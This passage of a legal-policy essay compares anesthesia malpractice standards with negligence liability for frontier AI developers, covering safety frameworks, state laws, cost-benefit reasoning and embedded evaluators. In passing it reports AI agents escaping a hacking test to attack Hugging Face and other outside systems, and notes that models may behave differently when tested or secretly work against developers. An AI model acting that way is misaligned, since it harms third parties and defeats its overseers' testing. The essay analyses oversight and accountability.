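A court deciding a negligence claim also needs to know what good practice is. That can come from custom (what people in the field usually do), a professional standard (what a recognized body tells its members they must do) or a statutory duty (what a legislature has ordered). By the end of 1986, anesthesiologists had a custom and a professional standard that largely matched it. Frontier AI developers have some common practices and a few new state laws, but no professional body.

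### How courts weigh custom, standards and statutes

For most defendants, following industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care. A shipping company that did what other shipping companies do has a good argument, but the jury may decide that they were all careless. American courts have traditionally deferred more to doctors. In many states, a doctor who followed the accepted practice of the specialty has met the standard of care, because judges doubted that jurors could second-guess medical opinion. Several states have since moved toward treating doctors like other defendants.

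A professional standard leaves a claimant with much less to prove, even though it is written by a private society and is not law. In the Washington Hospital Center case, the patient's expert had to persuade the jury that leading hospitals already used carbon dioxide monitors. Once the American Society of Anesthesiologists required a precaution, an expert could cite the requirement, and the defendant had to explain why it didn't apply.

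A court can find a defendant negligent because it broke a statute. Schepers (1988), in *Preventing Malpractice*, describes the case of Brenda Worthy, who had surgery in Georgia in 1981. A student nurse gave the anesthetic without supervision by an anesthetist or anesthesiologist, which violated state law. Worthy's heart stopped, and she was still in a coma when Schepers wrote. The trial court ruled that the anesthesia group had been negligent as a matter of law and left only causation and damages to a jury. Two higher courts in Georgia agreed.

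The same principles apply to AI companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to protect victims from the kind of harm that occurred. It says that courts also give a lot of weight to a failure to follow industry standards and customs. Evidence that a defendant complied carries less weight, because a court can still find that reasonable care required more.

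### Why anesthesiologists could agree

Anesthesiologists were unusually well placed to write a common rule. They had all gone through medical school and a residency in the same specialty, and one national society could vote on a text for the whole country. The nurses who gave anesthetics had their own association, which had formally endorsed the Harvard standards by December 1986, according to Schepers. Hospitals used similar machines, so the same failure, such as a loose hose, could happen in different hospitals.

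The list of required acts was also short, with seven standards at Harvard and two from the national society. Eichhorn notes that the national text defined "continual" and "continuous", so that nobody could argue later about whether a glance every few minutes was enough.

It helped that the rule mostly required anesthesiologists to do what they already believed in. Schepers cites a review of 1,500 major claims made to the insurer St. Paul Companies between 1976 and 1978. Of these, 308 involved anesthesia, and the reviewers most often blamed human error and lapses of vigilance by "otherwise competent individuals". Few anesthesiologists would have argued that inattention was a reasonable alternative way to practice.

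The profession was much worse at punishing people who ignored its rules. State medical boards took 2,108 formal disciplinary actions in 1985, or roughly four for every thousand of the country's approximately 528,000 practicing physicians. Schepers attributes this partly to poor funding and partly to doctors' dislike of judging one another. The society could write the standard, but courts and insurers had to provide most of the threat of enforcement.

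### How accurately lawsuits punished bad care

Agreement among experts did not make the courts accurate. *Standard of Care and Anesthesia Liability* (Cheney, Posner and colleagues, 1989) examined 1,004 lawsuits over anesthesia injuries. Anesthesiologists reviewed each file and judged whether the care was appropriate. The patient's side received a payment in over 80% of cases with substandard care, but also in over 40% of cases with appropriate care.

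Suppose 100 patients sue and half of them received substandard care. At rates of 80% and 40%, defendants would pay 40 of the 50 patients who received poor care and 20 of the 50 who received good care. A third of the payments would come from defendants who had done nothing wrong. Doctors had somewhat more incentive to take care than these rates suggest, because a careful doctor injures fewer patients and so is sued less often.

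The reviewers' judgments were imperfect too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, gave 112 anesthesiologists descriptions of 21 cases. For each case, some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else the same. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Severe injuries tended to attract both a harsh review and a payment, so the link between careless practice and payment may have been weaker than the 1989 study suggests.

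Because claims took years to close, most of the injuries in the 1989 study probably happened before the profession adopted a written standard in 1986. That standard may have made later lawsuits more accurate. But even without it, experts could tell a jury a good deal about what a competent anesthesiologist does. If the outcomes of lawsuits were this loosely related to the quality of care in anesthesia, the relationship will probably be even weaker in a field whose experts disagree about what good care is.

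Making a standard enforceable also discourages people from writing another one. Eichhorn thinks the American Society of Anesthesiologists is very unlikely to create any new detailed "standards of care", partly because the legal consequences are so large. The society now issues "practice parameters" instead, and some people argue that plaintiffs' lawyers treat those as standards anyway.

### What the developers' safety frameworks have in common

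No licensing board or professional society decides what an AI engineer must do. The nearest thing to a society is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, and its members are the companies themselves. An expert witness looking for a written standard would probably start with the companies' safety frameworks, where each developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it says it will apply if it finds them.

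The frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the same basic structure. Each company names capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, tests its new models for them, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has them. All three have a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, but they put it in different places:

- OpenAI, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, set its "High" threshold at meaningful help to a novice in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021.
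- Google DeepMind, in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, referred to people with low to medium resources and to additional harm on a severe scale.
- Anthropic, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, refers to significant help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree.

A model could cross one of these thresholds without crossing the others. The differences in 2025 were larger for hacking, because OpenAI and Google had formal thresholds and Anthropic did not. An expert could truthfully say that careful developers test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, but would find it much harder to say what test result should have stopped the release.

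The companies differ more over when to pause. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt development of a model that reached the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google's main checkpoint comes later, when an internal governance body decides whether a model's written safety case is good enough for the model to be released. Anthropic once had the most demanding commitment, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

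Custom depends on what companies do as well as what they write, and two companies paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems, stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A plaintiff's expert could present these pauses as the start of a custom that a developer whose model escapes from a test stops similar work until it has fixed the problem. The custom would be thin, since it would rest on only two companies and a few months of history, and each company chose for itself what to stop and for how long.

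The companies come closer to a common rule on outside testing. All three use outside testers, although their frameworks leave them much discretion over whom to invite and what access to give. In 2025 all three also signed the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter calls for independent evaluation of the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. An American claimant could cite the code as evidence of what careful developers have agreed to do. The developer would reply that it signed the code as a voluntary way of complying with European law, and it could also argue that one of the exceptions covered the model in question.

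Overall, the developers agree that they should have a framework, test for certain dangers and involve outsiders. They don't have a common rule on what level of danger is too high or what to do when safeguards aren't ready, and those questions would matter most in a lawsuit over a catastrophe.

### Whether a developer can lower its own standard

A company that writes its own standard can also weaken it, as Anthropic did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This could well be true, and a company that believes it isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, but the commitment still lasted only until it became hard to keep.

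The other two companies made similarly conditional commitments. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. Google wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. If courts judge each company by industry custom, one careless developer could lower the standard for all of them.

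The anesthesia standard was harder to weaken because no hospital or doctor could change it alone. Amending it took a vote of the national society. Eichhorn reports that in more than thirty years the society expanded the standard slightly several times and kept all of the original core requirements.

A withdrawn commitment may still help a claimant, because it suggests that the company recognized the danger and once thought the precaution was feasible. However, courts generally don't let a company's internal rules define the standard of care, because that would punish companies for aiming higher than the law requires. A jury may hear about the commitment, but the developer can answer that it had learned more by the time it withdrew it.

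Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability may also discourage a developer from investigating or documenting its models' risks, for fear of creating evidence against itself. A lawyer with this worry would prefer a framework with phrases like "where appropriate" to one with a specific number, because a plaintiff could show that the company had missed the number.

### Finding a whole industry careless

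The best-known answer is that courts don't need the industry to agree. In March 1928 the tug *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so the captains missed warnings that would have sent them into harbor. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

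Courts have occasionally applied this reasoning even to doctors. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington found two ophthalmologists negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although the specialty did not routinely test people under 40. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the patient had lost much of her sight. Such rulings are rare in medicine, but AI developers have a weaker claim than doctors to deference from the courts.

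So the second premise is too strong if it means that a claimant can't win without an agreed practice. But in both cases the court could name the missing precaution, see that it was cheap, and be fairly confident that it would have prevented the loss. After an attack with a biological weapon, the victims' lawyers would have to show the same things about a missing AI safeguard. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that there is little consensus about how to make many AI systems safe, beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming (hiring people to attack the system). A jury would struggle to judge a claim that a developer should have tested more unless an expert could say which test was missing and what it would have revealed.

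An agreed practice is easier to find for some accidents. In one hypothetical case that van der Merwe and colleagues described in 2024, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents got out of a hacking test, was fairly similar. A claimant in such a case could rely on a custom from computer security, where people who handle dangerous software have long known to isolate it from the internet. The claimant would not need a consensus about AI to show that a company testing hacking agents should keep them away from other people's computers.

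In harder cases the jury would depend on expert witnesses, and there may be few independent ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many of the field's leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. Anesthesia was also a small field, but the expert from Iowa who testified against the Washington hospital worked for a different hospital and had little to lose by testifying. An AI researcher who understands how a frontier model was trained may well have worked for the defendant or hope to work there.

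A *Hooper* ruling also comes after the accident. Anesthesiologists could read their standard before giving the next anesthetic, but an AI developer would have to guess what a court might say years later about a model it no longer sells. Most lawsuits settle before judgment, so there may be few rulings to learn from. This uncertainty might make some companies more careful, since a little extra care could noticeably improve their chances in court. It could also lead a company to spend money on lawyers and paperwork instead of safeguards, because it doesn't know which safeguards a court would accept.

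### What the state laws require

A legislature can write a rule if the industry can't agree on one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, as the third state law built on the same template, after California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. All three cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

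The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and response to serious incidents. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

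But the legislature set no thresholds of its own and did not require anyone to pause. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The law therefore makes a promise binding only while the company keeps it in the framework. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, SB 53 had been in force for almost two months and did not prevent the change.

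New York and Illinois impose similar duties. The laws differ mainly in how quickly companies must report incidents, how large the penalties are, and whether an outsider must check compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls SB 315 the first state law to require independent audits.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
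| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Private right to sue under the law | None stated | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |

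In December 2026, only California's law was in force, but New York was preparing to enforce its own. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the state had opened a portal for developers, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If these laws make developers much more careful, it will probably be by helping injured people win larger sums in ordinary lawsuits.

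### Whether breaking these laws could support a private suit

A victim probably can't sue under the statutes themselves. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the part of the RAISE Act on violations, gives enforcement to the attorney general and rules out any private right of action. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois also rules it out. California's statute doesn't expressly do so, but only the state's attorney general can collect the penalties, and California courts are reluctant to infer a private right that the legislature didn't clearly intend.

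The victim could still bring an ordinary negligence suit and use the violation as evidence. SB 53 doesn't rule this out, because it preserves existing rights and remedies and doesn't relieve developers of duties under other laws. The $1 million cap applies to the state's penalties and does not limit what a victim can recover. California courts presume negligence if a defendant broke a statute and thereby caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. In Illinois, breaking a safety statute is evidence of negligence but not conclusive proof.

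Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone with biological weapons, skips the test, and releases a model that helps someone kill 60 people. The developer has violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework. The victims' families could use this violation to argue that the developer was negligent, without having to prove what other developers do. They would still need to show that running the test would have led the developer to prevent the attack.

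The parents of a teenager who died after long conversations with a chatbot would get much less help from these laws. SB 53 concerns only catastrophic risks, and the deaths, serious injuries or damage must come from a single incident. A court would probably decide that the legislature wasn't trying to prevent individual suicides. The companies that AI agents hacked in 2026 would have a similar problem unless their losses were enormous. These laws therefore supply a duty mainly for catastrophes, while the lawsuits so far have been over other injuries.

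A vague framework is hard to violate, and a developer could also argue that a promise it wrote for itself isn't a legislative standard of care. In New York, it could add that lawmakers ruled out private suits "associated with violations" of the act and did not want victims to enforce it indirectly. This last argument may fail, because courts often let a claimant use a violation as evidence even when the statute creates no right to sue. Judges in New York and Illinois haven't been able to consider it because those states' laws haven't taken effect.

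The laws may also influence juries in a less direct way. In SB 53 the California legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing a safety framework "an industry best practice". A large developer without one would have trouble explaining why to a jury in any state. The finding would be less useful against a developer that had published a weak framework, because it concerns whether developers have frameworks more than what the frameworks say.

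Legislatures could also turn a published framework into a defense. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced that February, would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore escape liability by publishing those documents. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that even a liability shield that required companies to follow real safety rules would weaken their reasons to do more than the rules require.

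### Federal preemption

Congress could override the state laws but had not done so by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the federal attempts so far. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, the White House proposed a national standard in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July on a statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules. None of these is a statute, and critics dispute whether the president or the commission can preempt state law without one.

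The leading bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it would prevent states from adding duties for AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. These are the main subjects of the three state laws. The bill would leave generally applicable law in place, which probably includes ordinary negligence, so injured people could still sue. But they might lose the state duties that would help them prove carelessness.

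Trahan has since proposed a different approach, in which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may advance the new version without Obernolte, and that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Her office had released only an outline by the end of that month. A federal minimum could give plaintiffs in every state a common duty to cite, but it would help them most if Congress specified some of the safeguards itself instead of letting each company write its own.

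## Whether the precaution is cheap and its use can be checked

A legislature that wanted to name specific safeguards would have to decide which ones are worth their cost, as a jury must in a negligence suit when no statute or custom settles the question. That decision was fairly easy for anesthesia monitors. They cost little compared with the injuries they might prevent, doctors had good reason to think they worked, and someone reading the file later could usually tell whether the anesthetist had used them. An AI precaution can have one of these three properties without the other two.

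### The Learned Hand formula

American lawyers often compare costs and benefits with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether its owner had been careless to leave it unattended. Judge Learned Hand, who had also decided *The T.J. Hooper*, weighed the cost of the precaution against the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the form that economists now use, leaving out a precaution is negligent when

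B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the amount by which it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a $300 handrail lowers the chance of a $100,000 injury by half a percentage point. It prevents $500 of loss on average, so a landlord who leaves it out is negligent.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes *Hooper* similarly, as a comparison of the cost of a working radio with the cost of the lost cargo. Jurors seldom see the formula, because judges usually tell them to decide what a reasonable person would have done. But the lawyers still argue about its three quantities, and a claimant who can't say much about P has a weaker case.

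### What the monitors cost and what they saved

Whitcher and colleagues proposed equipping every operating room with nine monitors. Ream (1988), a coauthor of the study, summarized it in *Monitoring Seen Cost-Effective in Injury Prevention* and put the price at $22,500 per room, including $5,500 for a pulse oximeter and $4,600 for a capnograph. That came to about $7,000 a year. The study assumed the monitors would halve malpractice premiums, which were $69,429 per room, saving about $35,000 a year.

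These figures can be put into Hand's formula. If a room handles 1,000 anesthetics a year, the study's rate of 1.5 paid claims per 10,000 anesthetics gives 0.15 claims per room per year. Dividing the premium by 0.15 gives about $463,000 per claim, which can stand for L. Halving the claims prevents 0.075 of them a year, so P × L is about $35,000, or five times the $7,000 burden. The premium is an imperfect measure of the loss because it includes the insurer's expenses and leaves out harm to patients who were never paid.

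Ream acknowledges that the 50% reduction was the critical assumption and was difficult to prove. But the monitors would have paid for themselves by preventing only one claim in ten, so a hospital could be quite unsure how well they worked and still conclude that they were worth buying.

This also helps to explain why the disappointing trial of pulse oximetry did not settle whether oximeters reduce serious injuries. At a rate of 1.5 preventable serious injuries per 10,000 patients, researchers would expect only about three among the trial's 20,802 patients, too few to show whether oximeters had halved the number. Anesthesiologists had to rely on knowing how the devices worked, which was enough to see, without a trial, how an oximeter or a carbon dioxide detector could save a patient.

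Not everyone thought the monitors were cheap at the time. In 1986 Pierce called cost containment a major obstacle, and perhaps the main one, to buying and maintaining the best equipment. Part of the problem was that hospitals paid for the equipment while insurers saved on claims. Whitcher and colleagues assumed that competition would make insurers pass the savings on as lower premiums. If it didn't, a hospital could lose money on a precaution that was worth its cost to society as a whole.

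The formula also limits how much monitoring is worth buying. An editorial published with the study proposed a longer list of monitors at about four times the cost, roughly $28,000 per room per year. Its author reasoned that this was still less than the expected $35,000 saving, but the first set of monitors would already have produced most of that saving. The extra $21,000 would have been worth spending only if the additional devices prevented about 60% of the remaining claims. Ream concedes that nobody knew which order of adding monitors would reduce risk the most.

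The monitors' use was easy to check. An oximeter is visible in the room, hospitals keep purchase records, and the anesthetist writes readings on the patient's chart. For *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), anesthesiologists reviewed 1,175 closed claims from 17 insurers and found enough information in 1,097 of them (93%) to judge whether additional monitors would have prevented the harm. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which may have biased them. A chart can't prove that the anesthetist was paying attention, but a claimant's lawyer could usually find out which devices the anesthetist had used.

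### The same calculation for a delayed AI model

Suppose delaying a new model would cost its developer $1 billion, and the developer fears a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion. Under Hand's formula, the delay is worth its cost only if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point, for example from 3% to 1.9%.

Nobody can yet measure whether a delay lowered the risk of a catastrophe from 3% to 1.9%, because the industry's record without one is too short to rule out even an annual risk of 14%. The hospital had to know only whether monitors would prevent a tenth of a loss that insurers had already counted, but an AI developer doesn't know how large the loss would be or what fraction of it a delay would prevent.

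The size of the loss is uncertain too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $300 billion, a delay costing $1 billion would need to reduce its probability by only a third of a percentage point to be worth the cost. Doubling or tripling the estimated loss would cut the required reduction to a half or a third, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the estimates.

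Experts also disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as their developers intend could reduce it greatly. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that getting the risk very low would take many years and probably an international agreement. A defendant could quote Lifland to argue that a six-week delay would have made little difference, even though he wants a longer pause and would be unlikely to defend a developer that refused to slow down.

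They disagree partly because the benefit of a delay depends on what the staff do with the time, whether that work succeeds, and whether a less careful rival releases a similar model in the meantime. An oximeter's benefit to a patient didn't depend on what other hospitals were doing.

### Sorting the precautions

A court would find some other AI precautions easier to assess than delays. The ratings below are rough judgments because developers publish few figures on what their safeguards cost.

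| Precaution | Cost to the developer | Known benefit | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident logging | Low | Helps to find causes, but prevents little by itself | Whether logs exist and which systems they cover |
| Outside testing | Low to moderate | Finds some faults, but can't prove that none remain | Who did the testing, with what access, and what they reported |
| Security of model weights | High and continuing | Makes theft harder by an unknown amount | Security controls, through inspection and simulated attacks |
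| Release delay | High when rivals are close | Depends on the work done in the meantime | The release date, but usually not the original plan |
| Training pause | High when rivals are close | Depends on the work done in the meantime | Very little without access inside the company |

Incident logging is closest to an anesthesia monitor in cost and in how easily its use can be checked. Developers already store conversations and their agents' actions, so a searchable record of failures adds fairly little expense. An auditor can check it by causing a harmless failure and looking for it in the log. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation would even save careful developers money by reducing their exposure to liability. But they base this on industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and an AI developer's lawyers might still worry more about the evidence the logs would give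 a claimant.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied them could run the model without its developer's safeguards. Protecting them takes considerable work. ANI's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to security, alignment and related work and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show effort, but an insurer would also want to know how serious the issues were and how many remain. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate, and they think AI companies should be similarly responsible for misuse.

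Outside testing costs little compared with a frontier training run, but its benefit depends heavily on timing. Until recently, outsiders often saw a model only shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking the kind of access it recommends, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the attack did happen during an internal test rather than after a release. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, so a good test result is weaker evidence of safety.

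### The pauses of 2026

Developers' own decisions give some idea of how long the expensive precautions can delay training. After the short training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would postpone pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says the start would move from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision.

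He called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But a chief executive has reason to make his company's sacrifice sound large. The share price isn't a good measure either. Anthropic's stock rose 15.9% that day, which could suggest that investors weren't alarmed, but the critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, notes that index funds had to buy the stock because it was joining major indexes at that day's close.

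Tech Trenches also gives better evidence that the delay hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on October 26, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The filing listed it among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. False statements in such a filing carry legal penalties. Amodei had also written in October that holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause also suggests that it expected pausing to hurt its business, because companies have little reason to drop promises that are easy to keep.

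A pause therefore probably costs a leading developer far more, relative to any benefit the developer can demonstrate, than a set of monitors cost a hospital, though this evidence doesn't give a dollar figure for B.

Pauses are also hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but safety and security work is exempt. A single experiment may teach researchers both how to control a model and how to improve it, so the company would have to decide whether the experiment is exempt, and outsiders would find that decision hard to review.

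### When a small effect is enough

A defender of the liability route could answer that courts can start with precautions cheaper than pauses. If a logging system costs $10 million a year and the possible loss is $100 billion, the system is worth buying if it reduces the annual probability of that loss by just 0.01 percentage points. A jury might believe that it does without a precise estimate, much as a hospital in 1988 could buy monitors without proof that they would halve its claims. Liability could then push developers to adopt cheap precautions, even if it did nothing about expensive ones.

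This reply works well for precautions with an obvious purpose, such as keeping an agent that is practicing attacks off the public internet, but less well as a general rule. With a large enough L, almost any inexpensive measure passes the test if somebody claims a tiny reduction in risk, and a developer can't adopt every measure anyone proposes. Nobody can measure a reduction of one in 10,000. A claimant therefore still needs an expert to explain how the missing precaution would have helped, and has to prove that it would have prevented the accident that occurred. That is more plausible for isolating agents than for logging, since a log may record a disaster without preventing it.

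### Evaluators inside the companies

Better access could make the expensive precautions easier to check. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the plan at once, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

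In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

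After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. Outsiders could not have measured this themselves. The estimate is about the speed of development and doesn't show that any safeguard worked. But METR could use the same kind of access to find out when pretraining began and what the security staff did during the delay.

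Anthropic gave its other evaluators less. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. SecureBio was reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needed Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture has a conflict of interest because it runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays it directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing the use of embedded evaluators that have other significant business with the developer.

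OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, each with a limited task:

- Apollo Research is to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it will send six people for four months.
- METR is to examine misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment will test the systems that monitor models.
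- Transluce, which studies AI behavior, is to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training.

Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation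 existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo's publication terms are also mixed. According to Apollo's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not given them the employee-like access that Altman promised.

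By early December 2026, Anthropic had largely kept the pledge with one evaluator, and OpenAI had started a narrower arrangement. Even that could help a court, because if Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitors missed a certain kind of misconduct, the company could hardly claim later that it didn't know. An insurer could ask for the same report before offering coverage.

The evaluators' reports will still cover much less than anesthesia charts did. Anesthetists filled in a chart for every operation, whereas METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run and Transluce's project lasts six weeks. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but until then developers mostly decide who evaluates them and what those evaluators can see. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if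 companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

Even an evaluator with full access could not determine how much a precaution reduces the probability of harm. Suppose METR established that a developer had promised a six-week pause in training and resumed after two. A claimant injured by the resulting model would have excellent evidence of the broken promise, but would still need to show that the other four weeks of the pause would have prevented the injury.

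## Whether the developer could pay the damages

A claimant who could prove all of this would still have to collect the money, which was rarely a problem after an anesthesia injury. The 1988 premium figures work out to about $463,000 per paid claim. A malpractice policy could usually cover that amount, and the hospital was often a second defendant with its own insurance and assets. An AI catastrophe could cost more than the developer, its insurers and its investors could raise together.

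### The judgment-proof problem

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. Some victims then go unpaid, and the company has less reason to prevent the harm. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

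Shavell's model can be written in a slightly simplified form. Let x be what a company spends on care each year, p(x) the yearly probability of an accident at that level of spending, L the loss if the accident happens, and A the company's assets. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimize

x + p(x) × L

A company that is liable for any harm it causes, and looks only at its own average costs, will instead minimize

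x + p(x) × min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is whichever is smaller, the loss or the company's assets. Once the loss exceeds the assets, making it larger changes nothing for the company.

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200 billion harm from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $2 billion of harm a year, so society would gain from it. But a company with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion, so the precaution would save it an average of just $0.2 billion a year, and it would not pay for it. The company would need $100 billion in assets to break even on the precaution.

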